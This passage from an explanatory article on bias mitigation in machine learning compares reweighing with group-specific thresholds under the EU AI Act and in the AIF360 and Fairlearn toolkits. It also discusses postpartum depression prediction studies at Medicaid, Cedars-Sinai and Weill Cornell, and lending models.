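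The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses a narrower problem, access to the data. Data-protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, to process such information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the information, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

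Reweighing suits these conditions well because a provider can compute the weights, train the model and then delete the ethnicity column. The equalised-odds adjustment needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system runs, and the firm that makes the decisions is often a customer of the provider. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The limits on positive action would still apply, because permission to process data is not permission to treat groups differently.

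### What the software requires

Two open-source toolkits have made the methods easy to try. To use reweighing in AIF360, the user specifies which groups are privileged and which are not. One command then computes the weights, and another returns the same dataset with the weights attached. The finished system does not need to include anything from the toolkit.

AIF360 also has a tool for equalised odds, which works with yes-or-no predictions in two groups. Fairlearn's version, ThresholdOptimizer, uses a trained model's scores, handles more than two groups and can target demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. It requires each person's group for every prediction, so a firm that cannot lawfully collect this information cannot use it.

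*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, recommends reweighing as a reasonable first option for organisations that can retrain their model, because it takes little engineering work. It recommends ThresholdOptimizer for organisations that cannot retrain.

### Postpartum depression: one illness, two opposite results

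Some of the most detailed tests on real records concern depression after childbirth. Hospitals want to predict it because clinicians miss more than half of cases and a warning can prompt a referral before symptoms appear. The research shows how much the effect of reweighing depends on what the labels record.

In a 2021 study, Park and colleagues tested reweighing using records of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The original model predicted depression for Black patients at 31% of the rate for white patients. According to the review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, reweighing raised this to 79% and cut the gap in true positive rates from 19 points to 2. For a second outcome, the use of mental health services during pregnancy, the ratio rose from 45% to 85%. Reweighing did better than training without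 the race column.

Black women are less likely to receive a diagnosis or treatment, so low predictions for them may reflect missing diagnoses. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (2024), Wong, Saini and colleagues therefore trained models to predict the result of a depression questionnaire instead of a diagnosis. They used the records of 19,430 patients at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that gives the questionnaire to all patients after a live birth. In these records, patients from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than white patients to screen positive.

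Without weights, the models flagged minority patients more often, by an average of 23.8 percentage points, and missed their cases less often, by 18.4 points. Reweighing reduced the first difference to 2.2 points and reversed the second, so that the models missed minority patients' cases more often, by 1.8 points. This is a success by the usual measures, but it removed an advantage from patients whom doctors already underdiagnose. Wong and colleagues concluded that reweighing may perpetuate bias against these patients. The models were weak with or without weights, so the exact figures are not very informative. Ionescu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, later reproduced the direction of the changes in simulations.

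Ionescu and colleagues suggest using reweighing when positive predictions ought to be equally common in both groups and there is evidence that the records favour one group over the other. Park and colleagues' data plausibly meet these conditions, but the Cedars-Sinai data do not.

### A hospital that decided against reweighing

Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York came closer to actual use. In *Preparing for the bedside*, they evaluated a model before its planned introduction into a hospital's electronic records. The model would flag patients at risk of postpartum depression and suggest education, a social work referral or lifestyle advice. These interventions do little harm to someone who doesn't need them, so the team cared most about not missing cases.

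The original model used race and flagged white patients far more often than others. The team tried removing race and also tried three versions of reweighing. One version took the rates of depression from the hospital's records. The other two used a published rate of one in seven, because the records probably include only treated cases. The table gives results for 8,007 deliveries in 2019, of which 788 were followed by a recorded case of depression. Each model flagged patients whose predicted risk was above 0.3.

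| Version | Share of cases found | Share of flags that were correct | Gap in flags, white minus non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with race | 95% | 48% | 17.5 points |
| Race removed, model retrained | 94% | 70% | 9.4 points |
| Reweighed, hospital's rates | 66% | 75% | 6.2 points |
| Reweighed, published rate (two versions) | 71–72% | 70–71% | 6.8–7.5 points |

Reweighing left the smallest gaps, but it would have missed about 220 to 270 of the 788 cases, while the retrained model without race would have missed about 47. The team chose the model without race. Reviewers from the health system had also worried that clinicians would see race listed among the main reasons for a warning and not know how to use that information.

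The result is less damaging to reweighing than it looks, because all the versions ranked patients by risk about equally well. The version with the hospital's rates flagged fewer people, roughly 690 instead of 1,060, and a lower threshold would probably have recovered many of the missed cases. The weights alone should not have caused such a drop, since they keep the overall share of positive labels the same, and the published rate should have raised that share. Something else about the retraining may have differed. The comparison still reflects a real difficulty for hospitals, because a threshold chosen for one model may not suit its reweighed replacement.

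The risk was clearer in a test on 37,673 deliveries from a wider research network. White and non-white patients had almost the same recorded rates of depression, and the original model already flagged them about equally often. With weights based on the hospital's rates, the model flagged non-white patients 34.5% more often than white patients. The weights probably corrected for a difference that did not exist in the new population.

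Because of the evaluation, the health system's reviewers also decided to give more weight to differences in a model's predictions and error rates. They had previously focused on whether it contained sensitive attributes. In 2022, NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group where some of the team work, created a formal process for assessing bias and fairness, according to its *Dalio Center for Health Justice*.

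### Research on records and systems in use

These are all studies of past records. The Weill Cornell model was on its way into use, but without reweighing. The University of Florida study of pain after surgery, in which weighting for one attribute increased bias on another, used the records of 14,263 past patients and did not change anyone's care. In psychiatry, only a handful of studies have tried to counteract bias, according to *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, which lists one that used reweighing when predicting who would receive benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

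Group-specific thresholds are at a similar stage. The same depression study proposes a threshold adjustment and compares it with reweighing and a calibrated form of equalised odds on data from four populations. Medicine has a precedent for such thresholds that doesn't require machine learning. Wong and colleagues cite findings that low-income Black women in cities report milder symptoms on questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses, which led researchers to recommend lower cut-offs.

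Sometimes a better label makes both methods unnecessary. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted patients' future costs, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. Changing it to predict future illness significantly increased the share of Black patients who could benefit.

The credit tests described earlier also rerun old data, such as the TransUnion scores from 2003 and the German records from the 1970s. They show what a lender could have done, but no applicant gained or lost a loan because of them. A US lender that did set thresholds by race would have little reason to say so publicly, since that would amount to admitting disparate treatment. Lenders who want to reduce disparate impact more often search for a "less discriminatory alternative", another model that predicts about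 as well with a smaller gap between groups. Reweighing can produce candidates for that search, because the lender can judge the finished model on its results and run it without knowing anyone's race.
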